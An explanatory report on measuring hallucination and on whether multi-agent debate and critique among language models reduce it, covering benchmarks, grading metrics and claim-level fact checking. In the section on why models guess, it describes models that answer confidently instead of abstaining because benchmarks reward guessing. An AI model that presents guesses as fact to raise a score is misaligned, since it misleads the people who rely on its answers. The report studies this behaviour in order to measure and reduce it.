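# Does multi-round critique between language models reduce hallucination? How it is measured and what has been found

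## What counts as a hallucination, and what is multi-round critique?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large collection of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, whose writing is equally fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call a statement a *hallucination* if a model presents it as fact but it is false or unsupported by the reference a checker compares it with.

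In multi-round critique, one proposed remedy for hallucination, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually more than once. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed an early and influential version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Success could mean more correct answers, fewer fabricated claims or better detection of false claims, and a procedure can achieve one without the others.

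Some companies already use an informal version of the idea. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* that UK business leaders were checking one AI system's output with another. In the article's survey, by the research firm GWI, 56% of leaders said they had based a major decision on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

### Four kinds of error

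The simplest kind of hallucination is an arithmetic error. The expression 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27 equals 246. A model that answers 256 is presenting a false statement as fact, which counts as hallucination under the broad definition. But anyone with a calculator can find the error, and few people have arithmetic in mind when they worry about hallucination.

A contradicted claim is a factual statement that a reference source directly refutes. Checking one requires looking it up rather than doing a calculation. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, give the example "Metformin is first-line therapy in type 1 diabetes." A medical source refutes this, because metformin is the first-line drug for type 2.

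A fabricated claim is one that no available reference supports. Jang and colleagues give the example of a remark that some feature is "seen in roughly 12% of such presentations", when no source reports a figure. The number might be right, and a checker who looks only for contradictions will pass the claim. Whether it counts as fabricated depends partly on how much the checker can look up.

The fourth kind concerns a document the user has supplied. Suppose a model summarises a hospital discharge note and writes that the patient has a history of heart failure, which the note does not mention. The statement is unfaithful to the note even if the patient does have heart failure. A faithful summary of a mistaken note repeats the mistake. Researchers therefore distinguish factuality, which is agreement with what is known about the world, from faithfulness (also called groundedness), which is agreement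 with the material the model was given. Jang and colleagues also count self-contradiction as unfaithful, as when a rationale describes kidney function as normal and then recommends adjusting a dose for kidney impairment.

Other papers instead call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" if it contradicts the training data or the outside world.

### Why models guess

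To introduce their explanation of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Part of the cause lies in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. The argument of Kalai and colleagues is that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random errors, and the task is to sort the valid from the invalid. Any language model can serve as a sorter: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. The model's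 error rate as a writer then has a floor set by its error rate as a sorter:

err ≥ 2 × err(sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If no pattern separates right dates from wrong ones, sorting is little better than guessing, so err(sorting) approaches one half and the lower bound on err approaches 100%.

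This affects facts that appear only once in the training text, but not facts that are repeated often, such as national capitals. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's, in which the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. The prediction holds even if the training text contains no errors.

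It also does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Later training could push a language model towards that behaviour, but the second half of the explanation is that most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero, so guessing always scores higher on average. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth could give partial credit.

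*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later, peer-reviewed version, adds a real example. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answers almost every question, but more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. The lower bound on pretraining errors is a theorem, whereas the claim that accuracy tests encourage hallucination rests on an argument about what developers select for, which is plausible but harder to prove.

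### The procedures as sequences of calls

Every procedure below consists of model calls, in each of which a model receives text and returns text. An agent is one instance of a model with its own prompt and conversation history, so all the agents in a group may run on the same model. The only information that passes between agents is the text that the procedure copies from one to another.

| Procedure | What each call sees | Calls | Where the result comes from |
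|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | The question | 1 | The only answer |
| Self-correction | The question, then the model's own earlier answer | 2 for one revision, or 3 if criticism and revision are separate calls | The last revision |
| Self-consistency | The question alone | N | The most common of N answers |
| Multi-agent debate | The question and, after the first round, the other agents' latest answers | N agents × R rounds, sometimes 1 more | Convergence, a vote, or an extra call that combines the answers |
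| Writer and critic | Critic: the question and draft. Writer: the question, its draft and the criticism | 3 for one cycle, then 2 for each further cycle | The writer's last draft |
| Cross-examination | Examiner: the claim and the replies to its questions. Examinee: its claim and the questions | Depends on the number of questions | The examiner's ruling on whether the claim is true |

Self-consistency is important in this report because it is an alternative to debate that uses less compute. It also draws on several instances, but they never communicate. It works only where answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters do. A simple vote doesn't work for biographies of the same person, because two biographies will never match word for word.

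In the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, each agent first answers alone. The program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated response. In one of their examples, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent set up the algebra badly and reached 225 by trial and error, while the second correctly answered 595. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrected the number of rubies to 140 but subtracted 35 again when it counted the emeralds, and answered 560. After one more exchange both gave 595, whereas a vote over their original answers would have tied.

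That run took six calls, with two agents answering in each of three rounds, because the illustration counts the first independent answers as round 1. If counting started at the first exchange, the same run would have two rounds, so the number of rounds alone isn't enough to work out how much computation a method used. A fair test compares debate with other methods that use the same amount of computation, which here would be a vote over six answers.

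Some prompts used for critique also don't explicitly ask for it. Du and colleagues describe agents that criticise each other's responses, but one of their prompts asks only for an update "using the opinion of other agents as additional advice". It doesn't tell agents to look for mistakes, so an agent can comply either by checking the other solution line by line or by copying it.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate. Among the early groups, Du and co-workers want the agents to reach a common answer, Chan and co-workers do not require consensus, and Liang and co-workers have agents argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the exchange and extracts a solution. The review requires at least two agents that can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes self-correction,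 and also a writer with a separate critic if only the critic gives criticism.

Some hybrid systems are harder to classify. Jang and colleagues tested a panel in which three agents with specialist roles answer in parallel and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support, which takes four model calls. They also tested a layered system that takes seven calls: three agents propose answers, three more each read all the proposals and answer again, and a final agent combines the results. Their version of debate also ends with an agent that reads everything and gives the final answer. In all three systems, a model reads text written by other instances of itself and decides what to keep, so Jang and colleagues suggest that collaboration may succeed or fail for the same reasons as self-correction.

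Cross-examination produces a verdict on a claim, so it is a way to detect hallucinations and does not by itself improve the answer. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) took the idea from the questioning of witnesses in court. One model, the examinee, makes a claim. A second, the examiner, writes questions about the claim, which the program puts to the examinee one at a time. The examiner may ask follow-up questions, up to a limit of five turns, and then rules the claim "correct" or "incorrect". The same model can play both parts under different prompts. In the paper's example, the examinee claims that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. Asked directly who the god of marriage is, it answers Hymenaeus, and after one follow-up question the examiner rejects the original claim. Checking this one short sentence takes about eleven model calls, counting the one that produced it.

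"Debate" has an older meaning in AI safety, which can mislead readers who know the term from that field. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI agents argue before a human judge. As Du and colleagues describe the proposal, the agents take turns offering proof and humans assess the debate. It succeeds if the judge reaches the right decision, whether or not the agents agree. In the procedures examined here, the agents revise their own answers without a human reading the exchange, and researchers grade the final answer. Evidence about one kind of debate is therefore weak evidence about the other.

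### Why comparing instances might work, and why it might not

The case for critique rests on the hypothesis that a model's answers should vary across repeated samples when it has no firm basis for them, as the three birthdays did. Some researchers call this kind of error confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as producing answers that are arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across repeated generations. True answers that the training text has reinforced should stay the same. If so, comparing answers from several instances exposes errors that a single answer cannot reveal. Du and colleagues observed something similar. When asked, individual agents reported high confidence in every answer, but their answers differed on uncertain questions. On questions where every instance gave the same answer, an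 agent was very hard to persuade to change it.

The rival hypothesis is that instances of one model share their errors, because they have the same parameters and learned from the same text, including its mistakes and popular misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The right answer is 1. If two agents both answer 2, they have no disagreement to prompt a correction, and a third that answers 3 would only add another wrong answer.

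Even when agents give different answers, the disagreement shows only that at least one answer is wrong. Agents can find the faulty step in a mathematics problem by checking each other's working, but a birthday has no working to check. If three agents give three wrong dates, the best outcome is for them to abstain, yet a prompt that asks for an updated answer encourages them to choose one of the three.

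An experiment in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far each hypothesis holds. They had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and then, in a third call, judge whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the procedure returned the first answer; if not, it abstained. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to 9%, and right answers from 71% to 61%. About a third of the wrong answers passed the check for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Some may have passed because the judging call was lenient, but many are presumably errors that both samples shared. Comparing answers without any discussion can therefore remove many errors, though it also loses some correct answers, and discussion has to do better than that to justify the extra computation.

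## How is error measured when a question has one right answer?

Most debate experiments use questions with one right answer, because a program can then grade thousands of responses against an answer key. Arithmetic is the simplest case, since a calculator can produce the key and researchers can generate new expressions that were not in any model's training data.

Word problems also require turning a story into sums. GSM8K, the best-known set, holds about 8,500 school-level problems that take a few steps of basic arithmetic and end in a single number. The grader checks only that number. A variant called GSM-Hard keeps the stories but uses larger numbers. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of debate methods on 13 datasets, tested several models on GSM-Hard. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 75.4% of the competition problems in the MATH set but only 56.8% of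 GSM-Hard. Since the stories in GSM-Hard are at school level, many of its errors there are probably slips in long calculations.

MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each. The grader only has to compare letters, but guessing inflates scores. A model that knows 47 answers out of 100 and picks at random on the other 53 will get about 13 of those right by luck and score 60%. The same model would score about 52% on MMLU-Pro, a later version with ten options. Neither format has an option for "I don't know", so a model that follows the instructions has to present its guess as an answer.

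Some tasks have several acceptable answers but can still be graded objectively. In one chess task, the model reads the moves played so far and must name a square where a given piece can legally move. After White's pawn moves from e2 to e4 and Black's from e7 to e5, the white knight on g1 can go to e2, f3 or h3. A chess program lists those squares, and the grader accepts any of them. The task measures whether the model has kept track of the board, not whether it plays well. Du and colleagues used all four kinds of task in their first debate experiments.

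Wrong answers to short factual questions come closest to what people usually mean by hallucination. Each question in OpenAI's SimpleQA has a single name, date or number as its answer, and a grader sorts responses into "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Google researchers later released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of these questions with corrected answer keys and fewer near-duplicates.

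*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of the same kind for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, from memory, without documents or a search tool. The test adds a fourth grade for partly correct answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

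### Finding the answer in the response

Models rarely reply with a bare number or letter, so a program has to find the final answer in a paragraph. A common method is a regular expression, a pattern that matches phrases such as "the answer is (C)". Artificial Analysis uses regular expressions for its multiple-choice tests and a second model for many open answers, whose wording varies too much for a pattern to match.

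Patterns that reliably extract the answer from a single response can fail on a debate, because debaters quote each other. In the treasure-chest problem from the previous section, the right total is 595 and one agent answered 560. A grader that takes the last number in each response would extract 560 from "The total is 595, so I disagree with the other agent's 560" and mark a right answer wrong. It would also give a point to an agent that wrote "I still get 560, although the other agent has 595", because the last number is the answer that agent rejected. Taking the first number can also fail, since a reply may restate the other agent's view before giving its own.

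A model that answers alone has no other model's answer to quote, so this kind of error distorts the debate score but not the baseline. If one debate response in fifty lost a point this way, measured accuracy would fall by two percentage points. For each of the five models they tested, Li and colleagues found a smaller average gap than that between voting and Du and colleagues' debate procedure on text questions. The error can also favour debate, and researchers can't tell whether it raised or lowered the score unless they read the transcripts.

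A program that stops a debate once all agents agree, or takes a vote at the end, also has to extract each agent's answer. An extraction mistake at that point can change the result of the debate, and better grading afterwards can't correct it.

The easiest remedy is to have every agent put its final answer on a separate line in a fixed format, and to search only that line. Another is to use a model judge, a language model that compares the response with the key and classifies whether they match. A judge can avoid counting "I disagree with 560" as a vote for 560. Li and colleagues used xVerify, a model built for evaluation, to determine the final answers in all their experiments.

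Judges also make mistakes. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed most closely with human graders among the four models they compared. But the instructions they gave it contain two examples that are hard to reconcile. In one, the key is "100 million" and the grader should accept "100.2 million" as correct. In the other, the key is 28 (in millions) and the grader should mark "28.1 million" as only partly correct, because the answer has more detail than the key. A judge could reasonably follow either example on a similar question.

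Hedged answers are also difficult to grade, and debate may produce them often, since agents that fail to agree may report both views. One example in the grading instructions is the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, for which the correct answer is Carl Ginet. In the sample response, the model says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Under the instructions, this counts as not attempted, whereas a pattern match on the name would have marked it correct.

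### Accuracy and hallucination rates

Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. It doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention, so it can stay the same while the number of false statements falls sharply.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After some change, perhaps a round of critique, it gets 60 right and 15 wrong and abstains on the other 25. The common measures then give these results:

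| Measure | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 15% |
| Wrong answers among attempts | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong answers among all that were not right | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 100% | 37.5% |
| F-score, as in SimpleQA | harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are right | 60 | 68.6 |
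| Right minus wrong | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 20 | 45 |

Researchers could reasonably call any of the three shares of wrong answers a hallucination rate. A person who relies on whatever the model asserts should look at the share among attempted questions, which is one in five after the change. The share among all questions shows how many false answers a fixed workload will produce.

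AA-Omniscience uses the wrong answers among all that were not right. Writing c for correct answers, p for partly correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The example has no partly correct answers, so this formula gives the same 100% and 37.5% as the table. The rate depends a good deal on whether the grader marks an answer "incorrect" or "partly correct". If the grader marked 5 of the 15 wrong answers as partly correct, the rate would drop to 10/40, or 25%, even though the model's answers hadn't changed.

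The hallucination rate measures how often a model states something false, instead of giving a partial answer or abstaining, when it doesn't get a question right. A model that never abstains or gives a partial answer scores 100% if it makes any mistakes, whether it gets 60 questions right or 99. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the test, 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. The 88% applies only to the 47% of questions that the model didn't get right, so about 41% of all its responses were false.

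Real models show much the same pattern as the 100-question example. When AA-Omniscience appeared, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the top accuracy of 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. That works out to about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions for Grok 4 and about 49 for GPT-5. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, had an accuracy of only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave only about 22 wrong answers per 100.

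Critique could also raise accuracy while making hallucination worse. The improved model had 60 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 25 abstentions. Suppose agents then press one another to answer instead of abstaining, and the 25 abstentions become 10 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but false answers double from 15 to 30. An experiment that recorded only accuracy would show the gain but not the extra false answers.

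To combine the two outcomes in one number, Jackson and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones:

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. For the agents that challenge one another, it falls slightly, from 45 to 40.

That verdict depends on how heavily the index penalises a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, a model with probability q of being right scores q − k(1 − q) on average by answering. This is positive only if q is greater than k/(1 + k). The index sets k to 1, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. With k = 0.5, a possible revision that Jackson and colleagues mention, the threshold falls to one in three. A hospital might want k = 9, which would raise it to 90%.

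The index has two weaknesses in practice. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which at launch would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested, though the highest abstention rate among them was 58%. The prompt also states only that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, without specifying the penalty. This gives a model no basis for answering at 55% confidence but abstaining at 45%, so some of the differences between models may come from how they interpret the instruction.

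### Right answers from wrong steps

All the measures so far depend only on the final answer, but a model can reach the right answer through false statements. For example, in the sum from the previous section, 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, a model might write that 15 × 21 is 305 and 3 × 27 is 71, and then that 12 + 305 − 71 is 246. Both products are too small by 10, but the errors cancel because one product is added and the other is subtracted. The response would be graded as correct despite its two false statements.

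A response can contain false steps and still give the right answer, either because its errors cancel out or because, in a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess is right one time in four. These false steps matter in debate because agents read one another's reasoning as well as their answers. An agent may adopt a false step from a response with the right answer and use it later where no other error cancels it. Users who read the explanation will also see the false step.

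Step-level tests measure whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. ProcessBench, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in December 2024, contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, many of them at competition level. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that it had none. The model being tested reads the problem and the solution and has to return the number of that step, or −1 if every step is correct.

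The treasure-chest debate shows why the test is to find the first error. The agent that answered 560 had miscounted the emeralds, but its last step, adding up the three kinds of gem, contained no new mistake. Graders can agree that the solution first goes wrong at the emeralds, but if they had to label every step, they would disagree about whether the last one counts as an error.

ProcessBench scores flawed and sound solutions separately and takes the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. A critic that accepts every solution gets 100% on the sound ones and 0% on the flawed ones, so its overall score is 0. A critic that objects to every solution also scores 0. One that locates the first error in 50% of the flawed solutions and accepts 90% of the sound ones scores about 64. This balance is useful for judging critics in a debate, where an unfounded objection can lead another agent to abandon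 a right answer.

However, the test measures only whether a critic finds an error, and the critic still has to get the writer to correct it. It also covers only mathematics, so its scores may not carry over to isolated facts such as dates of birth. Proofs have no final number to check, so a grader has to judge the whole argument.

### Where frontier models stand

Frontier models now score so close to the maximum on the older tests that the results no longer separate good models from better ones. Leading models passed 95% on GSM8K in 2024. On MMLU they reach about 90%, and some of the remaining "errors" come from mistakes in the answer key. Artificial Analysis has dropped the harder MMLU-Pro from its main index, along with AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. ProcessBench probably has little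 room left for improvement, since OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored about 88 on it when the benchmark came out.

Any benefit from critique is hard to measure on a saturated dataset, where models already answer nearly every question correctly. Li and colleagues sampled 500 questions from each dataset. A model with 97% accuracy would get 15 of those wrong, so a debate that corrected a third of its errors would raise accuracy by one percentage point. The 95% margin of error on each score would be about 1.5 points. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, but it would still rest on 15 cases. Smaller models make more errors that critique could correct, and the five that Li and colleagues tested on text scored between 72% and 82% on MMLU when they answered directly. Gains on such models may not carry over to frontier models with near-perfect scores.

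SimpleQA is harder than the school and exam tests if the model has to answer from memory. In the two-answer experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 71% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. A search tool makes the test much easier because most of the answers are on the web, but the score then reflects how well the model looks things up.

Scores on the original AA-Omniscience questions rose quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index score, 4.8, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13 within days. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis, which released a new version with 3,000 questions in October. The company removed the questions that most models could answer and the 600 it had made public, and it replaced the grader with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

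Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders at the start of November 2026. The net score is the new name for the index, and a dash means that the model was outside the top three on that measure:

| Model | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | – | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 66% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 4% |

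The Opus accuracy was measured at a slightly lower effort setting than its net score. For the other models, the formulas give some of the missing figures. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's two figures imply that it was right on about 59%, was wrong on about 5%, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. Judged by accuracy alone, Carbon looks worse than Fable, but a user who switched to it would avoid about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions while losing about 9 right ones.

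Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate but was not among the top three on net score, so it must have been right on fewer than half the questions. On the older version, the lowest rate in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have abstained almost every time it didn't know the answer. A model that knows very little can therefore have a low rate. Gemini 4 Carbon led on net score but had a higher hallucination rate than Argon, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model "least likely to hallucinate".

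These figures also come from deliberately difficult questions, all in English. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the original set from authoritative sources, and they used the results of models from several laboratories to keep it hard. A model that is wrong on 5% of these questions may be wrong much less often on everyday ones, and the figures don't measure its error rate in other languages.

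Developers publish their own hallucination results in the system cards or model cards that accompany new models, but these results are harder to compare. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentary on such documents, reviewed Google's for Argon in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He reported that hallucinations were down, which agrees with the independent test, but complained that the safety report often gave scores without enough information to interpret them. He also complained that it compared Argon with different earlier models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead.

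## How are fabricated claims counted in longer answers?

A biography or medical explanation can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, so a single grade would hide most of its errors. Researchers split the text into short claims and check each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version of this method and tested it on biographies, using Wikipedia as the reference.

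### Splitting the answer into claims

The unit in FActScore is the atomic fact, a short statement that contains a single piece of information. A whole sentence is too large, because it can be half right. Take an invented passage: "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. She won her first Nobel Prize in chemistry, and she usually started work at 5.40 in the morning." It contains four claims:

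1. Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw.
2. Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891.
3. Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in chemistry.
4. Marie Curie usually started work at 5.40 in the morning.

A language model normally splits the answer into claims. It has to replace pronouns such as "she" with the person's name, because the checker sees one claim at a time and can't look up an unnamed person. It also has to keep every "not", since dropping one turns a true claim into a false one. Jang and colleagues then remove near-duplicates. Without that step, a model could raise its score by repeating a safe fact, and agents in a debate may well repeat one another's points.

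How a passage is split into claims affects its score. A reference book supports the first two of the four claims about Curie, so the passage scores 50%. If the splitter had kept those two as one claim, only one of three claims would be supported, and the passage would score 33%. Two studies with different splitting prompts can therefore report different rates for the same text.

### Finding evidence and labelling each claim

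FActScore then asks of each claim whether the chosen source supports it:

score of one answer = supported claims / all claims

The two remaining claims about Curie both lower the score. A source would contradict the claim about chemistry, because her first Nobel Prize was in physics, but it would probably not mention 5.40 in the morning. A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answers, so refusals don't count.

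*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind the score: that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. In medicine, the hardest of these to accept is that every claim matters equally, because a wrong dose would count no more than a wrong publication date.

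Wikipedia doesn't cover every topic in enough detail. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of questions on many subjects that call for long answers, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), an automatic checker. For each claim, SAFE has a model write a Google query, read the results and use them to write the next query. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

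*FactAlign* (2024), a study of how to train models to be more factual, replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search to save money. Its counts of unsupported claims per answer correlated less strongly with SAFE's (0.82) than its counts of supported claims did (0.93).

SAFE also reads only the short excerpts that appear in search results. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence for a technical claim may be in a table or footnote that no excerpt shows, so SAFE can mark a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous excerpt can also seem to confirm a false claim. The checker used in *HalluHard* opens the full page.

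Jang and colleagues label each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, to separate fabricated claims from contradicted ones. For their medical exam questions, the judge is Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. It first compares each claim with the case, the answer options and a doctor's explanation of the right answer. If these don't settle the claim, a keyword search retrieves 20 passages from a collection of about 347,000, taken from medical textbooks and a clinical reference work, and the judge checks the claim against them. If the claim is still unsettled, the judge labels it unverifiable, and it counts as fabricated.

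Some claims counted as fabricated will be true but obscure, so Jang and colleagues treat their fabrication rate as an upper bound. The rate also depends on the reference used to check the claims. In a pilot on 336 claims that the doctors' explanations had not settled, passages from the large collection settled 68%, compared with 42% for the passages that came with the dataset. About 108 of these claims would therefore have counted as fabricated with the large collection, and about 195 with the dataset's own passages.

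### True claims can disappear too

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, of which the reference supports 14, contradicts 2 and leaves 4 unverifiable. After a round of critique, the model that wrote it produces a shorter answer with 9 supported claims and 1 unverifiable one.

| Measure | Calculation | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision among verifiable claims | supported ÷ (supported + contradicted) | 87.5% | 100% |
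| Precision among all claims | supported ÷ all claims | 70% | 90% |
| Contradicted claims | contradicted ÷ all claims | 10% | 0% |
| Fabricated claims | unverifiable ÷ all claims | 20% | 10% |
| True claims kept | supported ÷ the 14 supported in the draft | 100% | 64% |

Precision among verifiable claims is unsuitable for measuring fabrication because it leaves out the four claims that no source can confirm or refute. If a model added 50 invented details of this kind, it would still score 87.5%, but its precision among all claims would fall.

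The revision has higher precision on both measures, but it drops five true facts. That may be acceptable for a reader who can't check anything, but not for a doctor who needs a full list of drug interactions. An answer that makes a single true claim has a precision of 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model can get a higher FActScore, without being more useful, by abstaining often or writing fewer facts.

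The missing measure is recall, the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. An open question rarely has a complete list of such facts. Researchers can write one, as Du and colleagues did for biographies, but a false claim about something outside the list then goes unnoticed. LongFact instead sets a target number of supported facts, K, based on how long people like answers to be:

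recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K = 20, the draft has a precision and a recall of 70%, so its F1 score is 70. The revision has a precision of 90% but a recall of 45%, so it scores 60. With K = 10, the draft's recall reaches the maximum and its score rises to 82, but the revision scores higher, at 90. The choice of K therefore determines how much missing facts lower the score, and a study should report its results for more than one value of K.

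*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of high precision with low recall in LongFact's own results. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1 score of only 73.5 at K = 64, so its recall must have been roughly 61%. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1 score at both K = 64 and K = 178, with 95.0 at the first but only 66.4 at the second.

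If an experiment on critique reports only precision, readers can't tell whether the writer corrected its errors or just wrote less. The simplest safeguard is to also publish the number of supported claims per answer.

Studies also differ in how they average results across answers. If 6 of 20 claims in one answer are unsupported (30%) and 1 of 10 in another (10%), the mean of the two percentages is 20%. Pooling the claims gives 7 unsupported out of 30, or 23%, because the longer answer counts for more. FActScore and Jang and colleagues average the percentages, so every answer has the same weight.

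### HalluHard

LongFact has become too easy for good models. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family has a hallucination rate of about 1% on it, even without web access. They designed HalluHard to be harder, with questions about specialised material, conversations of several turns, and a requirement to give sources.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of AI research tools for lawyers. Half the research questions draw on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on papers with between 5 and 30. After each of the first two answers from the model under test, a second model generates the user's follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, every prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

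The judge uses the citations to check *reference grounding*, whether the source exists and its details are right, and *content grounding*, whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model writes that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers don't change over time, so the claim fails the content check.

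For each claim, the judging program runs up to five searches and opens a few of the results at each step, including PDFs. It passes about 1,500 words of the most relevant text to GPT-5-mini, which judges the claim. If GPT-5-mini can't decide, a model with its own web search judges it instead. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and sampled five claims from each response, for at most 1,500 claims per model and field.

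Programming needs a different method, because a function that looks invented may be one the model defined a few lines earlier. The judge therefore reads the whole response and fails it if any package it installs, anything it imports, or any function or argument it uses doesn't exist.

Fan and colleagues ran two models both with and without web search. The rates below are percentages of claims, except for programming, where they are percentages of responses:

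| Field | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
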